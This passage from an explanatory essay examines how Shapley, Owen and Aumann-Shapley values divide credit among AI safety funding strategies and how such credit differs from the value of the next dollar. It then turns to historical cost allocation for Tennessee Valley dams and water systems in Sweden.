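Fujimoto and colleagues call a group a partnership if its members change nothing until all of them are present, and note that it behaves like a single player. The negotiators and inspectors who need each other are a partnership, so the versions with one player and with two describe the same situation, but coordination's total Shapley value differs between them. If coordination were split into ten necessary teams, it would get 5.55 points in total and compute controls would get 3.55. As the number of teams grows, coordination's total approaches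 6, its full counterfactual impact. A grantee who helps write the list of players therefore has an incentive to be listed as several necessary teams.

This problem also arises in voting. *False-Name Manipulations in Weighted Voting Games* (2014) gives an example with three parties that have two votes each. Each party's power, measured by its Shapley value, is one third. One party then splits into two, with one vote each. If a motion needs all six votes to pass, the two halves together have half the power. If it needs five, either half can supply the missing vote, and together they have only a sixth. If it needs four, they still have a third. In a weighted vote among n players, splitting in two can multiply a player's power by at most 2n/(n + 1) or divide it by at most (n + 1)/2. With many players, the possible loss is therefore much larger than the possible gain.

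In an example from Sempere, an Indian state with 10 million people spends $60 million on vaccination and reaches 30 percent of them. A charity spends $100,000 on reminders and raises this to 35 percent, or 500,000 more people. If the government counts as one player, the charity gets credit for half of the extra vaccinations, or 250,000, at a cost of $0.40 each. If the government instead consists of ten bodies, all of them necessary, the charity gets credit for one eleventh, or about 45,000, and its cost rises to $2.20 each.

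The charity's reminders are as effective as before, yet they look five and a half times as expensive. The ranking doesn't change here, because the government's cost is between $17 and $18.50 per vaccination under both groupings. But a funder could easily choose the wrong charity when comparing this one with another whose partners someone else counted differently. The charity's counterfactual cost is $0.20 per vaccination no matter how the government is divided.

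### Grouped players and the Owen value

Naudot, Ganguly and colleagues (2026) explain in *Dimensions of Power* that scores from different groupings aren't comparable, because changing the grouping changes the game. They also describe the Owen value (Owen, 1977), which keeps the detail without changing the totals. It applies the Shapley value twice, first between groups and then within each group.

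The Owen value uses only the orders in which the members of each group arrive consecutively. With negotiators and inspectors in one group and the other three strategies on their own, that leaves 48 of the 120 possible orders. The Owen value can also be calculated from dividends, by dividing each dividend equally among the groups involved and then dividing each group's share equally among its members involved. The 6-point dividend from chips and agreements then gives 3 points to compute controls and 1.5 to each coordination team. Compute controls are back at 6 points in total, and the two teams get 1.75 each, which adds up to the original 3.5.

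*Explaining Temporal Graph Predictions With Shapley Values* (2026) explains that the totals match because a member's Owen value is its contribution to its group's Shapley value. If only the negotiators were present, coordination would achieve nothing and its Shapley value would be 0. With both teams present, its Shapley value is 3.5, and the two teams are equally responsible for the difference. In *Highly mutually dependent unions and new axiomatizations of the Owen value*, He, Shan and Zhou (2025) list Owen's original axioms, which keep efficiency, additivity and the null-player condition but replace symmetry with two weaker requirements: equal treatment of interchangeable members of the same group, and equal totals for interchangeable groups.

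This fixes Sempere's example. If the ten government bodies form one group, the charity's cost returns to $0.40 per vaccination, and each body gets credit for 325,000 vaccinations at about $18.46 per vaccination. A funder can divide a strategy among any number of grantees without changing any other strategy's share. *Attributing Differences Between Forecast Runs to Input Changes* (2026) recommends the same approach for forecasts in bank stress tests, where detailed results must add up to the totals the bank has already reported for each group of inputs. The method can be applied at several levels, for instance to strategies, then organisations, then grants.

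Grouping grants also reduces the number of combinations to estimate. Twelve separate grants form 4,095 non-empty coalitions. If they belong to four groups of three, the Owen value needs only 207 of these, the ones in which at most one group is partly included. The paper on bank forecasts also requires that every combination can be run and makes economic sense. The same rule would help experts asked about safety grants, because they can't say much about part of a research programme combined with part of a treaty.

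Under the Owen value, the shares depend on how the funder chooses the groups. Suppose the funder moves the inspectors to the compute programme because they count chips. The negotiators then form their own group and receive half of the 6 points, while compute controls and the inspectors split the other half. This change in grouping alone raises the negotiators' share from 1.75 to 3.17 points and lowers that of compute controls from 6 to 4.5.

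Zhou, Xiao and Weng (2026), in *Owen-based Semantics and Hierarchy-Aware Explanation (O-Shap)*, found the same weakness in software that uses the Owen value to explain how models classify images. Standard methods group pixels by a regular grid, or by colour and position, which can cut an object in half or merge it with its background. The resulting explanations are noisy and can mislead. The paper proposes groups that follow the objects in the image instead. A funder can apply the same idea by grouping grants whose recipients would continue or stop together.

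Grouping doesn't help with the three cases of A and B. The Owen value splits a pair's dividend equally whether its members belong to one group or two, so both strategies still get 5 in every case.

### Criticism from machine learning

Researchers who use Shapley values to explain machine-learning predictions have argued about these problems for years. They treat a model's inputs, such as a loan applicant's income and age, as the players. The total they divide is usually the gap between the model's prediction and its average prediction.

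Much of the criticism concerns redundant inputs. Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020), in *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*, start with a model that has two inputs and add an exact copy of one of them. The copy adds no information, but it changes the shares of both original inputs. Two auditors of effectively the same model can then disagree about how much a sensitive characteristic matters if only one of them counts the copy as a player. *Quantifying Model Uniqueness in Heterogeneous AI Ecosystems* (2026) proves a related result about whole models. Two identical models, like the substitutes A and B on a smaller scale, are worth 1 separately and 1 together, so each gets a Shapley value of one half although either could be removed without losing any value.

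*MinShap* (Zheng and Raskutti, 2026) gives an example in which one input influences a second, the second influences a third, and only the third directly affects the outcome. Once the third input is known, the first two add no information about the outcome. Yet the Shapley values are 2/6, 5/6 and 11/6, so the two redundant inputs get 39 percent of the total. *MinShap* replaces the average of an input's contributions over all orders with the minimum, which is zero for any input that adds nothing in at least one order.

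This remedy doesn't suit a funder, because it works only if an input that adds nothing to one group also adds nothing to any larger group containing it. Complements violate this condition. Coordination adds nothing to research alone but adds 6 points once the other three strategies are in place. Its minimum contribution is zero, so the method would discard it as redundant. The method would also discard both of the complements A and B, although removing either one loses all the value.

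Credit for redundant work isn't always a mistake, either. Suppose an early paper leads to a safety standard, and the standard leads to a law. Once in force, the law protects people even if the paper has been forgotten. Someone predicting how well people are protected would leave the paper out, but someone dividing credit has good reason to include it because it led to the law. A funder would be wrong to treat that credit as a reason to pay for the paper again.

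Other critics look at inputs that work only in combination. Kumar and colleagues describe a model that multiplies several independent inputs, each with an average of zero. All the inputs get the same Shapley value, even if one is far larger than the rest. *InstaSHAP* (2025) attributes such results to the way Shapley values divide every interaction equally among the inputs involved, and warns that the effects of many interactions soon become impossible to separate. *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) constructs cases in which an input that is irrelevant to a prediction gets a larger value than a relevant one. The survey *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) lists misleading rankings and sensitivity to correlated inputs among the known limitations.

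The usual alternative, removing one input at a time, does worse on some of the same tests. *What Is a Skill Worth?* (2026) values the parts of "skills" (packages of instructions for AI agents). Its experiment planted a redundant pair of instructions, where either was enough, and a complementary pair, where both were necessary. Removing one instruction at a time gave zero to both redundant instructions and counted the value of the complementary pair twice. On real skills, the effects of single removals often added up to several times the true gain, or had the wrong sign. The paper's Shapley method identified the planted roles and came close to the correct total.

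Redundancy and interaction affect the Shapley values of safety strategies just as they affect those of model inputs, because the arithmetic depends only on the value function. Correlated data is mostly not a problem here, since a funder estimates what each combination of strategies would achieve instead of inferring it from inputs that tend to occur together. But some methods measure an input's effect by feeding a model combinations that never occur in real data, and Kumar and colleagues show that the model's outputs for those combinations can distort the explanation. Experts have a similar problem when they estimate the value of an AI treaty with no technical research behind it, because they are guessing about an unfamiliar situation.

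Kumar and colleagues cite a study in which many data scientists misunderstood the numbers from a popular Shapley tool but still relied on them to decide whether a model was ready for use. A funder's board will probably have less training than those data scientists, so it should see the pair interactions on the same page as the shares.

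## Deciding where the next dollar goes

A funder who has divided the credit still has to decide what to pay for next. Suppose that in the running example technical research is already fully funded, the other three programmes cost the same, and the funder can afford one of them. As before, governance is the best addition to research, even though it has the smallest Shapley value.

The shares don't reflect this, partly because they average over scenarios without research, while this funder is in a world where research already exists. The obvious fix is to take research as given and divide only the 15 points that the other three strategies can add to it.

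| Strategy | Original Shapley value | Shapley value with research in place | Points it adds to research alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute controls (C) | 6 | 7 | 5 |
| Coordination (K) | 3.5 | 3 | 0 |
| Governance (G) | 3 | 5 | 6 |

This moves governance from last place to second, but compute controls still come first. Coordination is not in place, but the new share for compute controls still gives weight to the 11 points they would add if it were.

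If there is money for two more programmes, the best pair is compute controls and coordination, which brings the total to 17 points. A funder who picks the best single programme and then the best addition to it ends up with governance and compute controls, for a total of 15, and so does one who follows the recalculated shares. The original shares pick the best pair, but only by luck. If research and governance had a dividend of 5.5 points instead of 4, governance would rank above coordination by original share (3.75 to 3.5), although compute controls and coordination would still be the better pair, by 17 points to 16.5.

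Only the whole table of combinations gets both decisions right. Anagnostides, Bhawalkar and colleagues (2026), in *Compensation Design*, write the general problem as

maximise v(S) over all S with Σ c_i ≤ B,

where c_i is the cost of member i, the sum runs over the members of S, and B is the budget. The formula contains no shares, and for four strategies a funder can solve it by reading down a list.

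Money often arrives in stages, so a funder may have to choose one programme now without knowing whether a second will follow. Let q be the chance that it will. Starting with governance removes 12 points, and the best follow-up removes 3 more. Starting with compute controls removes 11, and adding coordination later removes another 6. The expected total reductions are 12 + 3q and 11 + 6q, so compute controls are the better start if q is more than one third.

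### Credit for each dollar

So far each programme has been either absent or present at a fixed size. Real budgets can take any size, so let V(x) be the number of points removed when x lists the spending on every strategy. The next-dollar value of strategy i is the slope of V with respect to that strategy's budget, written V_i. A funder can also ask how much credit each dollar already spent deserves, and the usual answer is the *Aumann-Shapley value*, which Robert Aumann and Lloyd Shapley developed for games with a continuum of tiny players. If a is the list of current budgets, the credit per dollar for strategy i is

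c_i = ∫₀¹ V_i(t·a) dt.

The credit per dollar, c_i, is the strategy's next-dollar value averaged as all budgets rise from zero to their current levels in fixed proportion. A strategy's total credit is its budget times c_i. These credits sum to V(a) because each increase in V as the budgets rise is the sum of the separate budgets' contributions.

The path comes from treating each dollar as a player. Suppose a funder has spent $16 million on research and $4 million on governance. If all 20 million dollars arrive in random order, very nearly half of each budget will have arrived by the time half the dollars have. The mix stays close to four to one throughout, so averaging over the orders amounts to moving along the path. *On the Discrete Version of the Aumann–Shapley Cost‐Sharing Method* (Sprumont, 2005) covers goods that come in whole units, where the Aumann-Shapley price is the Shapley value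 of a game with every unit as its own player. *Monotonic Preference Aggregation Mechanisms for Purchasing a Shareable Resource* (2014) describes the difference from the ordinary Shapley value geometrically. If each player is one dimension of a cube, the ordinary value averages over paths along the edges, where one player at a time goes from absent to fully present, while the Aumann-Shapley value follows the diagonal.

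Assigning credit to whole strategies can divide the same total differently from assigning it dollar by dollar. Suppose spending x on one strategy and y on another produces a value of V = x·y². Neither strategy achieves anything without the other, but the result is more sensitive to spending on the second. The two strategies get half each if they are treated as whole players, but the first gets a third and the second two thirds if credit is assigned dollar by dollar.

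### When credit ranks strategies correctly

Credit per dollar looks backwards and next-dollar value looks forwards, but in one convenient case they agree on the ranking. A function is *homogeneous of degree r* if multiplying every budget by t multiplies the result by t^r:

V(t·x) = t^r · V(x).

Differentiating both sides with respect to x_i gives t·V_i(t·x) = t^r·V_i(x), so V_i(t·a) = t^(r−1)·V_i(a). Every strategy's next-dollar value therefore changes by the same factor along the path. Putting this into the integral gives

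c_i = V_i(a) · ∫₀¹ t^(r−1) dt = V_i(a) / r.

Since r is the same for every strategy, the one with the most credit per dollar also has the highest next-dollar value.

For example, let V = 6√x + 2√y, which is homogeneous of degree r = ½, with 9 spent on the first strategy and 4 on the second. The first has removed 18 points, or 2 per unit of money, and the second has removed 4, or 1 per unit. The next-dollar values are 1 and 0.5. Credit per dollar therefore ranks the strategies correctly but is twice what more money would achieve. That matters to a funder who is comparing AI safety with malaria nets, or with keeping the money for next year. The factor of two follows from Euler's theorem, which *Counteracting Inequality in Markets via Convex Pricing* (2020) proves. Under the theorem, multiplying each budget by its next-dollar value and adding the results gives r·V, which is half the total here.

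The ranking is by credit per dollar, which can differ from a ranking by total credit. Suppose V = √(xy), with 16 units of money spent on research and 4 on governance. The two strategies together remove 8 points and get credit for 4 each, but the next unit of money is worth 1 point in governance and a quarter of a point in research.

A homogeneous V can't be exactly right for AI safety, because it would grow without limit as budgets grew, and spending can't remove more than the 40 points of risk in the running example. But the ranking still holds if the ratios between next-dollar values stay constant as all budgets grow together. This also happens when V is any increasing function of a homogeneous one, such as one that levels off at 40. A funder can therefore ask experts whether the value of a dollar for research, relative to a dollar for governance, was the same when both fields were a tenth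 of their present size. If it was, past credit is a good guide to the ranking.

### Strategies that have run out of room

The answer will often be no. Suppose one strategy has quickly diminishing returns and another has steady ones:

V = 10(1 − e^(−x)) + 0.5y.

The first could be a kind of research with few people left to hire, and the second a new programme with plenty of useful work to do. With 5 units of money spent on each, the figures are:

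| | Points removed so far | Credit per unit | Value of the next unit, at the current slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| First strategy (x) | 9.93 | 1.99 | 0.07 |
| Second strategy (y) | 2.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The first strategy is four times as good as the second by credit, but more money would do seven times as much good in the second. The first strategy's next-dollar value falls below 0.5 once its budget passes 3, while its credit per unit stays above 0.5 until its budget reaches 20. When its budget is between 3 and 20, a funder who follows past credit will send money to the wrong strategy. Here, moving the second strategy's entire budget to the first would lower the total from 12.4 points to 10, while moving 2 units from the first to the second would raise it to 13.

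That last split is the best one for a budget of 10 because it makes the two next-dollar values equal. *DARA* (2026), a paper on advertising budgets, proves that the best split of a fixed budget equalizes these values across separate activities with diminishing returns. Otherwise, moving a little money from an activity with a lower next-dollar value to one with a higher value would raise the total. The paper states the result for every activity, but it holds only for those that receive money. If a strategy's first dollar is worth less than the others' last, it should get nothing.

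The rule also assumes that the activities don't interact. Suppose compute controls and coordination, with budgets x and y, together remove x·y points, and neither has any money yet. The next dollar is then worth zero in both, so the two values are equal, but a funder who looks at one budget at a time will never fund either. Picking one programme at a time causes the same problem, and the solution is again to compare whole combinations.

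*The Determination of Marginal Cost Prices under a Set of Axioms* (Samet and Tauman, 1982) shows why no formula can both give credit that adds up to the total and point to the right place for the next dollar. The paper studies rules for setting prices that satisfy four conditions. For instance, changing the units of measurement shouldn't matter, and two goods with the same effect on cost should have the same price. All the rules that satisfy these conditions average slopes along the same path from zero, and they differ only in how much weight they give each point on it. If the prices must cover the total cost, every point must get equal weight, which gives the Aumann-Shapley rule. Requiring that a price depend only on what happens near the current position instead puts all the weight on the end of the path, which gives the next-dollar value (up to a constant).

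Banks have this problem when they divide among their business units the capital they hold against losses. *Sharpening Shapley Allocation* (Scaringi and Bianchetti, 2025) compares the main methods and recommends the Shapley value as the best compromise between simplicity, mathematical properties, a realistic picture of risk and the amount of computation required. A bank may also use the division to decide which unit should grow, in which case the division has to meet a stricter condition. If a unit earns more for its assigned risk than the bank does as a whole, expanding that unit slightly should improve the bank's overall ratio of return to risk.

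Tasche (2007), in *Capital Allocation to Business Units and Sub-Portfolios*, shows that for smooth risk measures only the slopes pass this test reliably, and that they add up to the total only if the measure is homogeneous of degree 1. Calculating the bank's risk with and without each unit, then rescaling the differences until they add up, generally fails the test. Haimanko (2002), in *Marginal cost price rule for homogeneous cost functions*, proves a matching result for prices. When cost functions are homogeneous, marginal-cost prices are the only ones that satisfy standard versions of the axioms behind the Aumann-Shapley rule. Many measures of financial risk are homogeneous of degree 1, since doubling every holding doubles the risk, but nobody has a comparable reason to expect that doubling every safety budget would double the risk removed.

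For new grants, then, it is better to estimate the value of the next dollar directly. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2021-H2 S-process recommendations announcement* describes a way to do this. Each adviser gives every application a marginal value function, a curve that shows how much good they think each additional dollar would do. The advisers discuss and adjust their curves, and the funders decide how much to defer to each adviser. The curves handle saturation well, but because each application has a separate curve, they can't represent interactions between applications. An adviser who values a treaty group only if a chip-monitoring group also gets money has to guess what the others will fund.

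### Fair shares of a fixed budget

Some funders may want to spend in proportion to credit anyway, because it seems fair. Bei, Lu and colleagues (2026) work out what is lost by doing this in *Fair Division by Contribution*. In their example, a funder has $200,000 to divide among five research proposals, each of which can use up to $100,000. Each proposal's value grows in proportion to its grant. The proposals don't affect each other's results, but they are still substitutes because they compete for the same money. A coalition's worth is the most its members could achieve with the whole budget.

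| Proposal | Value per $1,000 | Shapley value | Best split ($1,000s) | Shapley-fair split ($1,000s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 856.7 | 100 | 61.9 |
| B | 3.1 | 166.7 | 100 | 38.9 |
| C | 3 | 156.7 | 0 | 37.8 |
| D | 2 | 90 | 0 | 32.5 |
| E | 1 | 40 | 0 | 28.9 |
| Total value | | 1,310 | 1,310 | 946.89 |

No split can give every proposal its full Shapley value, because money spent to produce A's 856.7 can't also go to the others. The fair split instead gives each proposal at least 72.2 percent of its Shapley value, the highest percentage that all five can reach. It produces more than an equal split, which achieves 764, but gives up 363 of the 1,310, or 28 percent.

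Proposal E shows where the loss comes from. It adds value only if it is among the first two to arrive, when there is still unused money, which happens in two fifths of the orders. It then adds 100, so its Shapley value is 40. All of that credit comes from orders in which at least three better proposals haven't yet arrived. The real funder has all five proposals available, but spends $28,900 on E that would have produced ten times as much in A.

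Bei and colleagues prove that if every proposal receives at least a given proportion of its Shapley value, the split achieves at least the same proportion of the best possible total. Each of the n proposals also gets at least that proportion of one nth of what it could achieve with the whole budget. But that proportion can be low. With diminishing or constant returns, some split always gives every proposal at least 1/(ln n + 1) of its Shapley value, which is 38 percent for five proposals and 18 percent for a hundred. In the worst cases, no split does much better as n grows.

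The fair split also treats similar proposals alike. B and C differ by only 3 percent in value per dollar, far too little for any reviewer to detect, but the best split fully funds one and gives the other nothing. This looks arbitrary, and it could discourage good teams from applying again. The funder can avoid this and lose much less value than under the fair split by paying for A in full and dividing the other $100,000 equally between B and C, for a total of 1,305. Choosing C over B by mistake would lower the best split's total by only 10.

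Fairness matters more when the players are people who depend on the money, or when a funder wants to keep several teams funded in case the favourite fails. The benefit of having backup teams belongs in the value function, where the funder can compare it with other benefits. The argument about people who depend on the money doesn't apply to whole strategies, because a strategy such as governance has no right to a share of the budget, and the people whom safety work protects gain nothing from an even split among approaches.

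The conflict disappears if the winners can pay the losers. Bei and colleagues describe an older proposal by the economist Hervé Moulin, in which the money goes where it does the most good and transfers then give each participant its Shapley value. E would receive 40 for standing aside. Such transfers make sense for heirs who own an estate together, but a grant applicant doesn't own part of the budget. A funder can still separate grants from credit, as Moulin does, by funding the best combination and using a table of credit for some other purpose, such as a report.

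### Paying teams that can stay away

When a funder offers prizes for safety results, teams decide for themselves whether to take part. Each will do so only if its payment covers its costs, which the funder may not know. Anagnostides and colleagues study this problem for platforms that pay contributors from a fixed budget, and compare two rules. One divides the budget in proportion to the participants' Shapley values. The other pays each participant a share of the budget equal to its marginal contribution to the group divided by the group's total value.

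The Shapley rule sometimes has no stable outcome, meaning that whichever teams take part, some team would do better by joining or leaving. This can happen even when each team's costs are tiny compared with the budget. The marginal rule always has a stable outcome if returns diminish and every team's cost is less than the budget. When no team's cost exceeds a proportion λ of the budget, its stable outcomes are all worth at least (1 − λ)/(2 − λ) of what a funder who knew all the costs could achieve. This bound is 47 percent for λ = 0.1 and approaches half as λ shrinks. No fixed payment rule that ignores costs can guarantee more than half. The Shapley rule's main weakness is instability, since it does nearly as well on average if teams keep adjusting their decisions sensibly over many rounds.

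These guarantees assume that each new participant adds less to a larger group. The marginal rule fails for complements. In the running example, the four counterfactual impacts sum to 30 while the total is 21, so payments under the rule would exceed the prize fund by 43 percent.

### Thresholds

Some grants achieve nothing until they reach a certain size. Suppose a system for monitoring chips costs $60 million to build and removes 6 points of risk once it works. With $59 million spent, the credit so far is zero, but the next million would remove 6 points. With $80 million spent, counting each million as a player and giving all 80 equal shares credits each with 0.075 points, but the next million would remove no more risk. The Aumann-Shapley formula doesn't apply at a jump, since V has no slope there. Haimanko (2001), in *Cost sharing*, extends the rule to some functions with sharp corners,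 but not to sudden jumps.

The philosophers Côté and Steuwer (2022) argue in *Better vaguely right than precisely wrong in effective altruism* that charity evaluators often overlook thresholds. They say that evaluators in effective altruism, a movement that tries to direct donations to where they do the most good, assume the next dollar will achieve about as much as the last one did. They call this habit "myopic marginalism". In their example, a farmer needs to clear a field of rocks that each take two people to lift. The first worker she hires can't move any of them. If she concludes that a second wouldn't either, she will never clear the field.

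The assumption is reasonable for bed nets, where each net protects about as many people as the one before. It fails for social change with a tipping point. Foot-binding in China lasted a thousand years and ended within a generation, once enough families had given it up. An evaluator who looked at past returns just before the tipping point would have rated the campaign against foot-binding a failure. Laws and treaties can work the same way, because a bill that falls one vote short protects nobody and an agreement may be worthless until the last major developer signs. A rule based on past returns will therefore tend to favour technical research, which produces a steady supply of usable results, over governance and coordination.

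Côté and Steuwer say the Shapley value is the right tool for such cases in principle, but usually needs too much information. It requires knowing what many hypothetical groups would achieve, and when there is a tipping point, nobody knows how large the group has to be. They are right about the information, but once the farmer knows that two people can lift a rock, she can already work out how many to hire. Knowing that each worker's Shapley value is half a rock doesn't help her decide. In these cases, a funder lacks the table of what each group would achieve, and dividing the total can't supply it.

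Côté and Steuwer agree that the problem is easy when the fixed cost is known, as with a water treatment plant. An unknown threshold is harder, though expected values help. Suppose the monitoring system is equally likely to need any amount between $20 million and $100 million. The first $20 million then achieves nothing, and each further million removes an expected 6/80 = 0.075 points. If the funder has to commit the money in advance and could otherwise remove 0.05 points per million elsewhere, a $40 million grant is a mistake, because it removes an expected 1.5 points when the same money would remove 2 elsewhere. A $100 million grant removes 6 points, compared with 5 elsewhere. The two uses break even at $60 million, so the funder should give the monitoring system either more than that or nothing.

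Suppose the funder has spent $60 million and the system still doesn't work. The spending has returned nothing so far, but the threshold must lie in the remaining $40 million, so each further million is now worth 0.15 points, twice as much as before. However, failure can also be a sign that no amount will work. If the funder originally thought there was a 50% chance of that, the value of the next million rises only from 0.0375 to 0.05 points, which is no better than the alternative. The decision depends on how likely it is that the threshold exists, which is hard to estimate without precedents. Nobody has negotiated a treaty on advanced AI before, and reformers in China had no earlier case to learn from when they opposed foot-binding, because it was practised only there.

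A cautious funder may prefer work with a proven record. Côté and Steuwer acknowledge the case for this, citing research in which up to 75 percent of the social programmes tested had no measurable benefit. But they answer that a test which can't detect success below a tipping point is useless for comparing gradual work with all-or-nothing work. They also consider it reasonable, but not compulsory, to avoid poorly understood odds. If many donors always do so, the same causes always go without money. Where no good estimate exists, they suggest looking at whether an organisation is transparent, well run and meets its goals, and whether those goals could plausibly lead to the intended result. They add that even rough Shapley estimates may be good enough to favour some programmes over others. Rough estimates of the table may be good enough for this too.

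### From the table to a decision

To choose the next grant, a funder should start from what is already funded, list every combination the budget allows, and pick the one with the highest estimated worth. If programmes can vary in size, the table needs more than one level of spending. With three levels (nothing, half and full), four strategies give 80 combinations besides funding nothing. If strategies interact only in pairs, 32 estimates are enough, 8 for single strategies and 24 for pairs. The levels should lie on both sides of any suspected threshold, because estimates for small grants alone can't show what a large one would do.

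The best choice may depend on one uncertain interaction, so the next step is to find out how far off its estimate can be before the ranking changes. In the example with research in place and money for two more programmes, compute controls and coordination beat governance and compute controls by 17 points to 15. They lead because they have a dividend of 6, and they stay ahead as long as it is above 4. If the experts' estimates of the two totals have independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 2 points, and the funder knows nothing else, there is about a 76 percent chance that the leading pair is better. With money for only one programme, the chance that governance is better than compute controls is about 64 percent under the same assumptions.

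Sometimes the uncertainty changes the choice. Suppose again that there is an even chance that counting chips won't help verify an agreement. Research, compute controls and coordination then remove either 17 points of risk or 11, for an average of 14, so governance and compute controls become the better pair at 15. Coordination is the better choice only if chip counting is more than two thirds likely to help. A funder who could find out first would choose the better pair in each case and expect to remove 16 points. A pilot study that settled the question would therefore be worth up to 1 point of risk reduction. The funder might not need a separate study, because compute controls belong to both pairs. The funder can pay for them first, see whether they make an agreement easier to check, and then choose between coordination and governance.

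The funder uses the Shapley values last, to check the table. If a strategy's share differs greatly from its place in the decision, the experts should be able to explain why. For governance, the explanation is that a law brings existing safety methods into use. If the experts can't explain the difference, the funder should ask them to re-estimate the combinations behind it before spending the money.

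## How dams, water systems and airports divided joint costs

Engineers had to divide the cost of joint projects long before Shapley published his value in 1953. A single dam can make a river navigable, hold back floods and generate electricity, and it costs much less than three dams that each do one of these things. Planners must then decide how much of the cost to assign to each purpose. In these problems a cost function, c(S), replaces the value function. It gives the lowest cost of serving exactly the members of S, so a smaller share is better for each member.

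### The Tennessee Valley dams

The US Congress created the Tennessee Valley Authority in 1933 to develop the Tennessee River. The law required the Authority's board to decide how much of its dams' cost to charge to flood control, navigation, fertilizer, national defence and power. *Tennessee Valley Authority Program*, a federal account of the Authority's costs and benefits, lists seven reports on this allocation. The last covered 16 dams, which had cost $562.8 million by June 1945.

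About $217.1 million of this had paid for things that only one purpose needed. To divide the other $345.6 million, the joint cost, the Authority estimated what a separate system would have cost for each purpose and subtracted what it had charged directly to that purpose. This left $184.3 million for navigation, $180.4 million for flood control and $246.3 million for power, or 30.2, 29.5 and 40.3 percent of their sum. The Authority rounded these shares to 30, 30 and 40 percent and used them to divide the joint cost.

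The Authority had long rounded its cost allocations. According to Young (1985), in *Cost Allocation*, it claimed in the 1930s to rely on judgment instead of any one formula. J. S. Ransmeier's 1942 study of the Authority found that it did use a formula and then rounded the results.

Parker (1943), the Authority's chief engineer, didn't think the choice of formula mattered much. He argued in *Allocation of the Tennessee Valley Authority Projects* that even a large change in how the joint cost is divided has a much smaller effect on each purpose's total cost. The 1945 figures support him only partly, because the joint cost was more than half of the total. Splitting the joint cost equally among the three purposes would have cut power's share of it from 40 to 33 percent, and power's share of the total cost from 47 to 43 percent.

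Civil engineers later refined the Authority's formula into the *separable costs-remaining benefits* method, which became their main textbook method for reservoirs. It has four steps:

1. Find each purpose's separable cost, which is the cost of the full project minus the cost of a project without that purpose.
2. Find the most that each purpose could justify paying. This is its benefit or the cost of serving it alone, whichever is lower.
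3. Subtract the separable cost from that limit to get the purpose's remaining benefit.
4. Charge each purpose its separable cost, and divide the rest of the bill in proportion to the remaining benefits.

The separable cost is a counterfactual impact measured in money. If a purpose's separable cost is higher than its benefit, the project should leave that purpose out.

The table shows these steps applied to Ransmeier's cost estimates for the Authority's dams, as reported by Young. It assumes that each purpose's benefit is at least as high as the cost of a project serving only that purpose. The full project costs $412.6 million. It would cost $367.4 million without navigation, $378.8 million without flood control, and $301.6 million without power. Some sums are off by $0.1 million because of rounding.

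| | Navigation | Flood control | Power | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cost alone | 163.5 | 140.8 | 250.1 | 554.4 |
| Separable cost | 45.2 | 33.8 | 111.0 | 190.0 |
| Remaining benefit | 118.3 | 107.1 | 139.1 | 364.5 |
| Part of the other 222.6 | 72.3 | 65.4 | 85.0 | 222.6 |
| Total charge | 117.5 | 99.2 | 196.0 | 412.6 |

Ransmeier also proposed tests for any such division. No purpose should pay more than it would cost to serve that purpose alone, and no group of purposes should pay more than a project built just for them. Game theorists arrived at the same conditions about a decade later. They gave the name *core* to the set of divisions that meet them all:

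Σ x_i ≤ c(S) for every coalition S, with the sum over the members of S,

where x_i is the charge to member i and all the charges sum to the full cost, c(N). There is an equivalent way to put this. Every group must pay at least the extra cost of including it, because if it pays less, the others must be paying more than they would without it.

The charges in the table easily meet the conditions for being in the core. For example, navigation and flood control together pay 216.6, while a project for those two alone would cost 301.6. The Shapley value gives charges of 117.8, 100.8 and 194.0, which are also in the core and within $2 million of the engineers' figure for every purpose. Shapley proved that his value is always in the core when each member adds less cost to a larger group than to any smaller one inside it. Tijs and Driessen (1986), in *Game Theory and Cost Allocation Problems*, note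 that most of the Authority's cost problems had this property.

### Three towns and a water plant

Young, Okada and Hashimoto (1982), in *Cost Allocation in Water Resources Development*, compare the methods on an invented example. Towns A, B and C can build water plants separately or together. In millions of dollars a year, the costs are:

c(A) = 6.5, c(B) = 4.2, c(C) = 1.5,

c(AB) = 10.3, c(BC) = 5.3, c(AC) = 8.0, c(ABC) = 10.6.

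B lies between the other two, so A and C save nothing by cooperating without it. One plant for all three saves 1.6 compared with three separate plants.

Charging each town its marginal cost, the amount it adds to the cost of serving the others, would leave 2.4 of the 10.6 total unpaid. A adds 10.6 − 5.3 = 5.3, B adds 2.6 and C adds 0.3, which sum to only 8.2. The charges fall short because each town costs less to add once the others have paid for a large plant.

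Charging by population covers the whole bill but gives A a reason to leave. A has two thirds of the people and would pay 7.07, but could supply itself for 6.5. If charged by water use, A would pay even more, 7.42.

Of the six orders in which the towns could sign up, A adds 6.5 in the three where it signs before B, 6.1 in the one where it signs after B but before C, and 5.3 in the two where it signs last. Its Shapley charge is therefore 6.03. The same calculation gives 3.53 for B and 1.03 for C. No town pays more than it would alone, and no pair does either:

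| Pair | Shapley charges | Cost on their own |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | 9.57 | 10.3 |
| B and C | 4.57 | 5.3 |
| A and C | 7.07 | 8.0 |

The charges are therefore in the core, but so are many others. The *nucleolus* is the single division that makes the smallest saving of any coalition as large as possible, then the second smallest, and so on. A coalition's saving is what its members would pay on their own minus what they pay in the joint project. Here, every town saves 0.53 under the nucleolus, so the charges are 5.97, 3.67 and 0.97. Whenever the core isn't empty, the nucleolus is in it.

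A variant, the *proportional nucleolus*, divides what a coalition's members save in the joint project by what they could save by cooperating among themselves, and makes the smallest of these ratios as large as possible. In the example it charges 6.5, 2.6 and 1.5. B gets the entire saving of 1.6 because A and C can't save anything without B. These charges are in the core, but A and C pay what they would pay alone, so they have little reason to sign.

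### Eighteen municipalities in Sweden

Young and colleagues then studied a real case in Skåne, southern Sweden, where 18 municipalities needed more water. Eighteen municipalities can form 262,143 coalitions, so the team grouped them into six units by location and existing pipes. For each of the 63 possible coalitions of these units, the team calculated the cheapest way to meet the growth in demand forecast for 1970 to 1980. Six separate systems would have cost 108.61 million kronor, and one joint system 83.82 million.

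The table lists the most populous unit first, names each unit after one of its towns, and gives charges in millions of kronor. The "weak" nucleolus measures each coalition's gap per member.

| Method | Malmö | Helsingborg | Ängelholm | Lund | Trelleborg | Kävlinge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cost alone | 20.81 | 17.08 | 21.95 | 15.88 | 21.98 | 10.91 |
| By population | 34.22 | 21.00 | 10.13 | 8.22 | 7.07 | 3.19 |
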